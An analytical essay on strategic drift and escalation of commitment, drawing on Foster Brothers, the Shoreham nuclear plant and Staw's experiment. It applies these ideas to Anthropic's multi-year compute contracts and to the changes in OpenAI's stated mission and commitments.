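Johnson (1989), in *Leadership, Symbolic Action and Strategic Change*, attributes most of the change at Foster Brothers to symbolic acts by a small group of executives and a consultant. Reasoned argument and analysis achieved little. The consultant called the chief executive by his first name and publicly snubbed the powerful buying executives. The group opened new shops that looked quite different and put them under separate management, and stories of their success spread through the chain. They had staff wear badges with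 their first names. When that did not change enough, they required staff to wear clothes from the new shops, so that people had to "wear the new strategy", as one executive put it. Some senior doubters changed their minds, and some of the strongest opponents left.

Johnson argues that everyday habits had upheld the old assumptions, so changing those habits reached people whom a strategy paper would not. This is plausible, but the new shops were also a trial that produced visible results away from the old chain of command, and he does not separate the effect of the sales from the effect of the badges. Quinn's executives had also used trials and symbolic acts.

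In 1985, shortly after Foster Brothers had refurbished its menswear shops, Ward White made an unsolicited bid for the company. Foster Brothers accepted a counterbid of £113 million from Sears, a British retail group unrelated to the American store. Sears's menswear division did badly, and in 1992 it sold what was left of Foster Brothers and another chain to their managers for £1. Sears kept the property and two other chains that had come with the purchase. The menswear business collapsed in 1998. The Independent's *Administrators shut 50 Fosters shops* reported that branded sportswear had cut into sales of its own denim and casual clothes.

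Drift explains the slump in the early 1980s better than it explains the collapse more than a decade later. Several former employees who commented on the company's history blame its owners for the collapse, and the price in 1985 suggests that the business still had considerable value then.

### Johnson's objection to Quinn

Johnson agreed with Quinn that companies usually develop strategy in small steps, but he disputed the reason. Quinn's executives said they moved gradually to test ideas, cope with uncertainty and win support. But managers who applied the same assumptions to each new problem would also produce a series of small, related steps, because each answer would resemble the last. Someone looking only at the sequence of decisions could not tell which process had produced it.

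Asking the managers doesn't settle the matter either. They may sincerely believe that they are testing and learning, but Johnson argued that this belief doesn't show that they do. He thought logical incrementalism could be a rationalisation, a tidy reason people give for what they did out of habit. If so, it would be unwise to base advice for other companies on it.

This is a serious problem for Quinn, who relied heavily on such testimony. In his article, he called one executive's description of starting with vague concerns perhaps the most articulate short statement of how executives manage the process. The description may be accurate, but a manager at Foster Brothers could have described the fashion range in much the same way, as a modest start that drew on the company's strengths and let it see how customers responded.

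Johnson's evidence has a similar weakness, since he also relied on interviews. Managers explaining a slump may find it convenient to blame culture because no one person is responsible for it. Quinn had anticipated part of the problem. He praised executives who kept contacts outside the formal reporting system and challenged a new consensus as soon as it formed. But such contacts help only if managers can believe what they hear, and Foster Brothers' managers already had market research.

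On most of the five conditions, Foster Brothers was well placed to learn. It could drop a clothing range easily, it survived some bad years, and its low prices, overseas suppliers and cheap distribution fitted together closely. It failed the conditions on goals and feedback because its goal was narrow and largely unexamined, and the feedback it received did not change what managers believed. The feedback condition should therefore require that feedback arrives in time and that the people who receive it can conclude from it that they were wrong.

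### Whether small steps add up to large changes

If Johnson is right, companies should seldom change direction through small steps. NASA's history is a counterexample, and researchers have also tested the idea on groups of companies. Many of these researchers start from punctuated equilibrium, the theory that companies go through long periods of minor adjustment interrupted by short bursts in which nearly everything changes.

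*Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (Romanelli and Tushman, 1994) tested the theory on American makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business computers that preceded networks of PCs. A large majority of the transformations it found were rapid and affected most or all areas of a company's activity. Small changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power did not accumulate into a transformation. Major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both influenced whether a company transformed.

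The results were more mixed in a calmer industry. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995 and found that abrupt and gradual transformations were both common. Abrupt transformation was more likely after a major change in regulation or when a new top executive came from outside, which fits what Johnson says about outsiders. But severe falls in performance made transformation less likely, whereas in Johnson's sequence they help cause it. A struggling bank may lack the money or time to change. Companies that transformed abruptly did not perform significantly better or worse afterwards.

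Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, looked instead at companies that seemed to be changing all the time. Between 1993 and 1995 they studied business units at nine computer companies and carried out 81 interviews. They compared three units whose product development was going well with three where it was going badly. The successful units had 20 of their 21 projects on time for the market, compared with 2 of 19 at the struggling units.

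Managers in the successful units ran many small experiments instead of relying on one forecast or waiting for events. At a unit the researchers called Midas, an experimental product took five to ten developers, compared with 40 for a core product. Managers in the successful units also assigned particular people to think about the future. At another unit, Cruising, managers had been enjoying high profit margins while their market share slipped. A long-range planner pointed out that they were missing the whole low end of the market, and by the time of the study, Cruising had low-end products in its range.

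The successful units also replaced products on a fixed schedule. Midas released a new core product every 24 months, and its managers started planning the next one before they had finished with the last. On a schedule like this, people have to think about replacing a product while it is still selling, whereas Foster Brothers' managers began to question their strategy when profits fell. The struggling unit Saturn had a highly structured development process, but nobody checked partway through whether the business case still held, and one of its products sold a tenth of what the company expected.

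Brown and Eisenhardt judged success mainly by whether people in the units reported that projects were on schedule and free of problems. They also left out the three units with middling results, which sharpens the contrast. Punctuality does matter in this industry. *Incremental revolution* (Edelman and Benning, 2004) cites a study in which high-technology products that were on budget but six months late earned 33% less over five years, while those on time but over budget earned only 4% less. But a company can deliver every product on time without changing its direction.

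Brown and Eisenhardt studied how business units developed products over about two years, whereas Romanelli and Tushman studied the transformation of whole companies, so their findings are compatible. Brown and Eisenhardt do point to Hewlett-Packard, which changed from an instruments company into a computer company through a steady flow of new products, but they did not measure how often this happens.

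Edelman and Benning suggest that the result depends on the setting, and that constant small changes can add up to large ones in turbulent industries. Their article reviews earlier work and proposes a model, without a new test. But in the comparison between banks and minicomputer makers, gradual transformation was common in the calmer industry, so an industry's speed can't be the whole explanation. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count changes. Edelman and Benning cite an argument that a run of ordinary decisions can look revolutionary in hindsight, and a researcher working from infrequent records might well count such a run as a single jump.

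*Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation*, which Johnson co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Tesco, Cadbury Schweppes and Smith & Nephew as rare cases of companies that transformed themselves and performed strongly for 20 years. Tesco's rival Sainsbury led the industry until its results declined in the 1990s, and its management acted only after the decline.

Researchers have tested more directly whether logical incrementalism improves performance in public services, with conflicting results. Andrews, Boyne and colleagues (*Strategy formulation, strategy content and performance*, 2009) studied 47 service departments in Welsh local government, controlling for past performance and spending. Departments that formed strategy by logical incrementalism did worse, as did those with no strategy process. But Andrews, Beynon and Genc (*Strategy implementation and public service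 effectiveness, efficiency and equity*, 2017) found that Turkish municipal departments with a "logical-incremental" style did better on effectiveness, efficiency and equity.

The same label refers to how departments choose a strategy in the Welsh study and to how they carry it out in the Turkish one. The Turkish style also combined planning with gradual adjustment, and the researchers used perceptions of performance. *Strategy implementation and public service performance*, by Andrews, Boyne and colleagues, found that no implementation style was likely to improve results by itself, and that the style had to suit the strategy. These studies test Quinn's theory only loosely, because a council department cannot sell off a service as General Mills sold its toy business, and it may have to keep running one that works badly. The Welsh result still counts against treating logical incrementalism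 as good practice everywhere.

### Telling drift from healthy adaptation

A drifting company may make as many changes as a learning one, so counting changes doesn't help tell them apart. An outsider can learn more by checking what the company changed, when, and in response to what. The cases suggest four signs of drift to look for in a company's documents.

| Sign of drift | What to compare | What healthy adaptation looks like |
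|---|---|---|
| The company relaxes a standard each time it is about to bind | Dates of revisions with dates of the results that would have triggered the standard | The company sometimes accepts a delay or a cost to meet the standard |
| Managers put every bad result down to poor execution or bad luck | Explanations of missed targets over several years | Some explanations name a mistaken assumption, and later plans drop it |
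| New ventures rely on the same methods and measures as the old business | Budgets, staffing and targets of the new ventures | Some ventures have their own staff and their own test of success |
| Critics leave, and the decisions they opposed stand | Warnings and departures with later decisions | Some objections lead to a recorded change of course |

The first sign is probably the easiest to check and also the easiest to misread. A retailer might promise to drop any clothing line whose sales fall by 20% in a year. If a favourite line is down 19% and the managers raise the limit to 30%, they may be protecting the line, or they may have found that a wet summer hurt every shop in the country. The reason is seldom clear from one revision, but three revisions in the same direction, each made just before a line would have been dropped, are much harder to explain as learning.

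It also matters whether the managers gave their reason before they knew the result, and whether the new limit could still lead them to drop something. Even a clear pattern may have another cause, since managers sometimes relax a standard to protect money they have already spent. The comparison requires dated versions of the standard, which most companies never publish. Some AI developers do publish them for their safety frameworks, as Anthropic does for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

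## The Shoreham nuclear plant and the AI compute contracts: commitments that grow

A company can persist with a failing project because of the money it has already spent, even when its managers see that the project is failing. Quinn's executives committed in stages partly so that they could stop after a bad result, but this gives little protection if each stage makes the next harder to refuse. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island approved it piece by piece for more than twenty years and never sold any electricity from it. AI developers now sign contracts for computing power that run to hundreds of billions of dollars, some lasting into the 2040s.

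### Twenty-three years at Shoreham

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier east of New York City, announced that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham for an estimated $75 million. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines how the cost passed $5 billion over the next 23 years, until the company abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so the cost rose more than fifteenfold after inflation.

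The first decision was easy to defend because demand for electricity on Long Island was growing fast and nuclear power looked cheap. In the late 1960s the company enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts because it expected a bigger reactor to produce cheaper electricity, but the redesign delayed the project. Local opponents fought the application, and the company did not get its construction permit until 1973. Oil prices soared later that year. Since the company burned oil in nearly all its other plants, a nuclear one now seemed worth more, even at a higher price.

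After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators demanded new equipment and workable plans for evacuating the area around each plant. The company paid for the changes because much of Shoreham was already built. In 1983 the county government concluded that nobody could evacuate that part of Long Island safely and refused to take part in the planning, so the company wrote an evacuation plan that relied on its own employees. Abandoning the plant would have meant writing off billions of dollars, with no assurance that state regulators would let the company recover the money from customers. The 1989 agreement provided that assurance through rate increases that kept the company solvent.

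A company can overspend enormously without making a choice that looks wrong at the time. Suppose a finished plant is worth $2 billion and engineers estimate that it will cost $1.2 billion to complete. After the company spends that money, new rules and delays mean that completion will cost another $1.5 billion. The company can't recover the first sum, so paying $1.5 billion for something worth $2 billion still makes sense. If the same thing happens again at $1.8 billion, the company will have paid $4.5 billion for a $2 billion plant. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, built a broadly similar simulation, in which "escalation" occurs although nobody makes a decision error.

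The forecast is a weak point in the example. Managers whose last two estimates of the remaining cost were far too low have good reason to distrust the third, but those who feel responsible for the project may be the least willing to do so. Ross and Staw's study gives some support to the idea that the reasons for persisting change over time. In their model, managers start a project because its economic prospects are good. As results worsen, they continue because they need to justify themselves and have made public promises, and eventually because the organisation itself has come to depend on the project.

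Shoreham was a poor candidate for Quinn's method by the five conditions. A half-built nuclear plant is worth very little, so the company could not reverse its steps. The most important feedback, whether the authorities would let the plant run, came after the company had spent nearly all the money.

### Staw's experiment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. Barry Staw, who later co-wrote the Shoreham study, tested one cause of it in a 1976 experiment called *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half learned that a different executive had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well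 over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and had them all divide a further $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and then heard bad news gave their division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Helping a struggling division can be reasonable, but that doesn't explain the full $13 million, because students who saw the same bad results without having made the original choice gave several million dollars less. Staw concluded that people put in more money partly to show that they had been right.

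Later attempts to replicate the result have been less successful. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's public record of replications lists one mixed outcome and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled 35 years of research, provides stronger evidence than this one experiment. It supported both personal responsibility and the amount already spent as causes of escalation, and found that people escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money. The effect of past spending also differs between deciding whether to use something already paid for and deciding whether to put more into an unfinished project. AI developers face both decisions because they must fill the capacity they have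 bought and choose whether to order more.

### When persisting is rational

Lock-in occurs when past commitments make changing course too costly, even for a clear-headed decision-maker. Pankaj Ghemawat, then at Harvard Business School, put it at the centre of strategy in his 1991 book *Commitment*. He traced the persistence of strategies to four sources: specialised assets that a company cannot sell for anything near their cost, assets it has given up and cannot easily get back, the time it takes to build new capacity, and the slowness of organisations to change. He also argued that companies gain a lasting advantage through choices that are hard to reverse, because competitors can quickly copy anything that is easy to do and undo. He therefore advised managers to analyse those few choices in depth before making them, whereas Quinn advised delaying such commitments until late.

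The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can become locked in to the worse of two technologies even when every adopter chooses sensibly. In his example, both technologies improve as more people adopt them. The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, and so chooses A. That improves A, so the next adopter chooses it too. After 100 adoptions, the payoff from A is 20, but the payoff from B would have been 34 if everyone had chosen B instead. By then, someone who switched to B alone would still get only 4.

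Escalation and lock-in look alike from outside because the company keeps paying in both cases. A company is locked in if a newcomer who inherited its contracts and half-built assets would also carry on. If the newcomer would stop, the people in charge are probably escalating. Staw's students who had not made the first choice were newcomers in this sense, and Grove applied the same test at Intel when he asked what a successor would do about memory chips. Lock-in can still follow from a bad decision, because signing a contract may have been foolish even if honouring it is now the best choice left.

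### What Anthropic has signed

AI companies use "compute" to mean computing power, which in practice is specialised chips and the buildings and electricity needed to run them. Anthropic rents most of its compute from larger companies, and had to disclose its obligations when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. In an amended filing on November 2, it reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

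Three cloud providers account for about 31% of the November 2 total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum that Anthropic must pay each of them whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference between its spending and the minimum |
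| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal gives Anthropic more than 220,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026).

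About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because it belongs to agreements that include usable termination rights or take effect only if conditions are met, such as a supplier getting the money and permits to build (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion without such exits. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven large contracts worth $630 billion in the company's first filing and found that 70% of their value was non-cancellable. Most of the flexible part falls in later years, and only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 comes under conditional or terminable agreements. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed amount.

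Anthropic carries the risk that customers will want less compute than it has ordered. Its suppliers carry the risks that they will fail to build on time and that Anthropic will be unable to pay. Several have increased their exposure to the second risk by lending to Anthropic or buying its shares. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during a breach, and that each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years becomes about $1.56 billion.

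Outside lenders may bear some of the risk that the chips lose value. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom would reportedly protect the safest portion of the debt against a fall in the chips' resale value.

### OpenAI and the large technology companies

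The best-known total for OpenAI's commitments is the figure Altman gave in November 2025, about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It is a poor guide to what OpenAI is bound to pay today, because it is over a year old and mixes firm orders with plans. The deals behind it ranged from a $250 billion contract for Microsoft's cloud services to a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia, which is far easier to abandon. OpenAI also reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, and Oracle borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle and its lenders would bear part of the loss.

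The large technology companies that supply the developers have commitments of their own. Amazon had about $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Sean notes. At the end of September 2026, its cloud customers had ordered about $578 billion of undelivered services, and Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of that sum. Adding the suppliers' obligations to the developers' would count some capacity twice. When Amazon leases a building to serve Anthropic, the capacity appears both as Amazon's obligation to a landlord and as Anthropic's obligation to Amazon. The suppliers also have more to fall back on than Anthropic and OpenAI do, because they have profitable businesses that could absorb some losses and could use spare data centres for other cloud customers.

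### Fifty-three quarters of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, $895.4 billion is a little over 13 years of revenue. This shows how large the commitment is, but it is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay, since its revenue is growing and the payments run to 2045.

Revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The payments due in the first twelve months are about equal to a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to have paid $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. About $378 billion of that falls in the three and a quarter years after the first twelve months, so payments rise to an average of $116 billion a year. The remaining payments average about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

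The difficult period is therefore from late 2027 to 2030. If revenue stayed at its current level, the payments would be 1.7 times revenue. Steady growth of roughly 20% a year would raise revenue enough to cover the payments but leave nothing for staff or other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. To hold the scheduled payments to that share, its revenue would have to grow by roughly 45% a year. Its revenue grew by close to that percentage in the last quarter alone, though few companies of this size have kept up that annual rate for four years.

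Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). Together these would cover more than two years of the scheduled payments even if revenue stopped, but not salaries or any additional compute. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year, which satisfies Quinn's fifth condition as far as the company's own finances go. Several years of growth well below its plans would be much more dangerous.

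Quinn's third condition, that feedback arrives before the next step, is harder to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Planning this way can partly substitute for feedback, but only if the forecast is sound, and Anthropic has very little history to base a forecast on.

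### Why a pause costs more under fixed contracts

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model may want to hold the model back while it builds better safeguards. Suppose the model would bring in $4 billion over the next three months and need $2 billion of compute to serve customers. If the developer rents compute by the hour, a three-month delay costs it $2 billion, because it loses the revenue but avoids the expense. If it has already promised to pay for the compute and has no other use for it, the same delay costs $4 billion. The promised payment is not in itself a reason to release the model, since the developer owes it either way, but the developer no longer saves $2 billion by waiting.

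Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, just over 1% of its commitments to suppliers as of that autumn. If a rival released a comparable model during a pause, customers could switch at once, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

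A pause could also make money harder to raise. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a delay that held back revenue might hold back this money too. Anthropic has redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay could last before it missed them. Anthropic is also now a public company, with shareholders who bought their stakes expecting rapid growth.

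Even unbiased executives with no stake in the original contracts would face the same financial trade-off and might release the model for the same reason. A developer can reduce the problem before it signs, for instance by keeping more of its capacity on short contracts, but these cost more, so being able to stop between stages has to be worth the difference. Anthropic says that compute under short-term commitments costs it significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones. It named $5 billion of such short-term compute as a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

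### Reselling compute or finding another use for it

Someone defending the contracts could reply that a half-built Shoreham was no use to anyone, while a data centre can run many models for many customers. A developer that decides not to train a model could use the chips to serve its existing models, give them to safety researchers or rent them out. On this view, buying compute would commit the company to very little.

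The SpaceX deal supports this reply. xAI built its Colossus data centres to train its own models, and its parent company, SpaceX, now rents capacity there to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's spending on short-term compute also shows that someone would have paid well for spare capacity in the summer of 2026. That autumn, Anthropic postponed a training run even though it had already signed most of these contracts.

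But resale works best when only one company has capacity to spare. If demand for AI fell generally, or if a serious accident led governments to stop several developers at the same time, they would all try to sell at once and prices would collapse. A developer is most likely to need the money under those conditions. The right to resell also depends on the contract, and a developer that must pay a cloud provider a minimum cannot transfer that obligation to a third party unless the provider agrees.

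Serving customers is the easiest alternative use of the compute as long as demand exceeds supply. Safety research earns no revenue, so the company has to pay for the compute it uses from other sales or reserves. OpenAI's experience, described earlier, shows that a safety team can struggle to get even the compute that leaders have publicly promised it.

The reply is therefore stronger for pausing training than for withholding a release. A developer that pauses training can turn the chips over to paying customers, and may even earn more for a while. A developer that withholds a finished model gives up the product it expected to sell, and the freed chips help only if customers want more of its older models. Although the contracts don't require Anthropic to train any particular model, they do require it to earn a great deal of money, which in practice means releasing models that customers will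 pay for.

### What would count as escalation

So far Anthropic's commitments do not look like those in Staw's experiment, because the company increased them while its business was succeeding. It took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike Shoreham's owner, it had evidently ordered too little capacity in advance, because it then needed a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

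The third quarter was less clear. Compute costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) reports for the whole first half. A drop in one quarter could easily reflect the premium for short-term capacity. Escalation would become a more plausible explanation if the ratio kept falling after cheaper long-term capacity arrived and the company kept signing larger contracts.

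Dated forecasts would be better evidence than the size of the orders. Amodei's 10th-percentile rule implies that actual revenue should rarely fall below the planning scenario. If it repeatedly did, a well-run company would revise its forecast and order less. A company that instead began planning around its median forecast, and found a new argument that the old rule had been too cautious, would be repeating what happened at Shoreham, where each disappointing estimate was followed by another optimistic one. Outsiders could check for this if Anthropic published its past planning scenarios alongside its results.

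The agreements with termination rights and unmet conditions offer another test. If a supplier missed a deadline while Anthropic's revenue was below forecast, letting the contract lapse would show that the company could actually leave. Extending it might also be wise if compute had become scarce, but the reasons should concern future demand and prices. Anthropic might argue that it has already designed its software for those chips. That argument describes lock-in if it includes an estimate of the switching cost, but without one it may only reflect a reluctance to admit a mistake.

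It would help if people who did not sign the contracts judged whether to add to them. Investors would normally do some of this, and new ones put up tens of billions of dollars in November. Suppliers' judgement is worth less, because Google, Amazon and Broadcom profit from selling Anthropic more compute and may finance purchases that an independent lender would refuse. A board could ask directors or outside analysts who had no part in the earlier deals to review each large addition, and give them the cost of leaving as well as the cost of continuing. The reviews will probably be most informative from late 2027 onward, when the scheduled payments start to rise well above their first-year level.

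## OpenAI's mission and the uses of a vague goal

Compute contracts bind AI developers to exact sums for years ahead, but their published goals are much looser. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", a goal that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI could accept. Quinn thought executives had good reasons for keeping a goal this broad, but those reasons are harder to apply to a company's promises about when it would stop.

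### Why Quinn's executives avoided precise goals

Quinn explained why executives keep goals vague in his 1977 article on goals and later in a chapter of his book. Once a chief executive announces a precise goal, people build budgets and reputations around it, which makes it hard to change when the facts change. Opponents who could never agree on an alternative can unite against a specific proposal. Subordinates may conclude that the question is closed and stop offering ideas, which leaves more decisions to top executives. Competitors also learn what the company is planning.

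If General Mills had announced in 1968 that it would soon earn a third of its profit from toys, for example, its cereal managers would have known exactly what to oppose, and the owners of toy companies could have asked a higher price for their businesses.

Quinn did want some goals to be precise. The executives he studied gave operating divisions exact near-term targets, and they made a company-wide goal specific when they had to force action on an urgent problem or mark a clear break with the past. They kept the overall direction vague only while they were still learning what it should be.

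Precise targets can also do harm that has little to do with office politics. *Goals Gone Wild*, a paper on the side effects of goal-setting, describes how the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and how staff across the company responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Mintzberg warned in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994) that planners can lose nuance and qualification when they turn general thoughts into specific directives.

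### Strategic ambiguity

Strategic ambiguity means wording a goal so that different groups can read it differently and still act together. Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, developed the idea in a 1984 article. He argued that clarity, which most teachers and managers treated as the mark of good communication, was a poor standard for organisations whose members have conflicting goals. An ambiguous goal lets them cooperate without first settling their differences, an effect he called "unified diversity". It also makes change easier, because leaders can reinterpret the goal without replacing it.

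Eisenberg's third effect is that people fill the gaps in a vague statement according to what they already think of the speaker, so ambiguity helps leaders whose audience trusts them and protects those who already hold power. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises Annette Markham's 1996 case study of this problem at a small design company. Ambiguity is supposed to encourage many viewpoints, but unequal power may keep employees from expressing theirs freely, so a vague instruction may leave the manager with more freedom than the staff.

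Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, spent three years following a British business school's vague goal of becoming more international. A committee had to work out what that meant. The researchers conducted 34 interviews with its members, in three rounds, and observed ten meetings. Senior academics took the goal to mean publishing in international journals, which they already did, so they saw no need to change. Junior academics treated it as a helpful background to their own careers. Administrators wanted exchange programmes, and senior managers wanted approval from an international accrediting agency.

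These groups kept their different readings throughout the three years and afterwards. They still worked together when the agency's panel visited, and the school won its accreditation.

This supports Eisenberg, but the vague goal did not produce the cooperation by itself. The agency had said when it would return and what kind of evidence it wanted. One committee member said that, apart from accreditation, "we haven't got a clue what it means to be an international school". People could act together without agreeing on the goal because an outside body had given them a fairly definite test to pass.

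Carton, Murphy and Clark, in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (2014), measured how the wording of goals relates to performance. They scored the vision statements of 151 Californian hospitals for words that readers can picture, and counted the values each hospital listed. They then compared 30-day readmissions of heart-attack patients at the 92 hospitals with full data. Vivid statements were associated with about two fewer readmissions per hospital per year, but only where hospitals listed few values.

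In a second study, 62 teams of three people designed toys. Some teams read that customers would enjoy the company's toys, while others read a more vivid version, that the toys would "make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile". When the company listed one value, children rated the designs from teams given the vivid wording about 16 points higher out of 100. When it listed nine, the wording made no significant difference.

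The researchers kept the two toy statements equally specific, so the experiment shows the benefit of a shared mental picture but provides little evidence about precision. "Benefits all of humanity" gives employees no such picture, which suggests that it would do little to help them coordinate. OpenAI also may not have made the phrase vague on purpose. In an article that Knowledge at Wharton summarises, Carton and Lucas explain that leaders often write abstract visions because people think abstractly about the distant future. Quinn's first condition requires leaders to keep a goal broad on purpose, and the wording alone cannot show that OpenAI's leaders did.

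### How OpenAI's goal changed

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. They wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The aim was very broad, but it included a financial limit that an outsider could check.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build AGI directly but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

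OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, cited both the promise to assist a rival and the cap on returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

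The contract with Microsoft reportedly came to define AGI differently from OpenAI's Charter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, which relied on reporting by The Information, the system also had to generate at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI under its Charter but not under the contract, for example if a system did most office work better than people but earned very little because competitors offered something similar.

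In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public-benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. Under a new agreement with Microsoft, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

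Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission at the restructuring. Earlier versions in its tax filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it may appear, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter also lacked the word. OpenAI made its safety promises elsewhere in that document.

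In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) kept OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and added five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not define AGI or repeat the 2018 Charter's promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) took the omission of the promise to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

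The broad aim has therefore hardly changed in eleven years, while OpenAI has dropped or stopped repeating several of the more specific commitments around it. Some of these changes may well reflect learning. OpenAI's leaders discovered that training large models cost billions of dollars, and they gave that reason publicly in 2019. The cap was also hindering fundraising by 2025, when SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the restructuring. This resembles the first sign of drift, in which a company relaxes a standard just before the standard would constrain it. That case is harder to make for the promise to assist a rival, since there is no public evidence that OpenAI was close to having to keep it.

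### Who can accept which reading

A safety researcher can read "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" as a duty to prevent disasters, even if that means delay. An investor can read it as a reason to sell useful products to as many people as possible. A regulator may read it as a sign that the company has accepted a public responsibility. All of them can support OpenAI for a while, as the groups at the business school supported internationalisation.

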